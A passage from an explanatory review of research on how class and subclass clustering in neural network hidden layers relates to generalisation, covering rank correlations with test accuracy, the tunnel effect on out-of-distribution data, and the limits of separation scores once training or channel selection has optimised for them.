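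They compared this score with test accuracy using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of networks the same way and 0 if they do so for half the pairs. The correlation was 0.70 for the subclass silhouette, so the two rankings agreed on about 85% of pairs. Three other measures of subgroups reached 0.71 to 0.73. Measures of how sharply the loss changes when the weights are disturbed had done best in an earlier large comparison, but they reached only 0.37 to 0.47 here.

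Most of the networks classified nearly all their training images correctly, so training accuracy could hardly have distinguished them. The correlation doesn't prove that subgroups cause good generalisation, because a setting such as dropout could affect both. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (Carbonnelle, 2022) describes how subgroups could arise without labels. On artificial data with known clusters, training raised a unit's response to the clusters within a class that already activated it most and lowered its response to the class's other clusters.

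The labels also affect how distinct the subclasses stay. *Probing clustering in neural network representations* (2023) found that subclasses formed much clearer clusters when the broad classes combined unrelated things than when they followed a natural hierarchy.

Compactness can also make a network less accurate on unfamiliar data. Masarczyk and colleagues found that the tunnel makes networks generalise worse to images from other sources. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024) describes their results: probe accuracy on the original kind of images kept rising with depth, while accuracy on other kinds fell rapidly once the tunnel began. The paper suggests neural collapse in the intermediate layers as the likely cause. It also suggests that the effect may be weaker in networks trained on large data sets, so not every model can be assumed to have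 a tunnel.

### Scores as training targets

When training or pruning optimises a score, a better score mostly shows that the optimisation worked. A network can raise its silhouette score by duplicating a useful unit or memorising the training examples, and a reader can't tell these from real progress from the score alone.

Saffar and colleagues tried dense layers of different sizes in the cats-and-dogs network and calculated the centre-based separation index, which is the share of points closer to the centre of their own class than to the centre of any other class.

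| Units in each dense layer | Index on training images | Index on test images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.918 | 0.911 | 92.2% |
| 30 | 0.978 | 0.920 | 89.8% |
| 50 | 0.983 | 0.899 | 89.8% |

The training index ranks the largest layers best, although they are less accurate on new images. Even the test index ranks a layer with 30 units above one with 11. Saffar and colleagues avoided the largest layers by treating a big rise in the training index across the dense layers as a warning of overfitting.

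Selection has a similar effect to training. The 34 channels, out of 768, were chosen because they raised the separation index, so the selection itself produced part of the rise from 0.88 to 0.916. A fair check would be to calculate the index on images not used in the selection, and to compare the chosen channels with random sets of 34.

In Apicella and colleagues' networks, the GDV improved in almost all cases. The added losses trained the layers toward a goal closely related to the GDV, though not the GDV itself, so the improvement mainly confirms that the method worked as designed. It doesn't show that better-separated hidden layers caused the higher accuracy. One could test that by adding the same losses with labels unrelated to the task. If accuracy rose just as much, the benefit would come from the extra constraint on training rather than from separating the classes.
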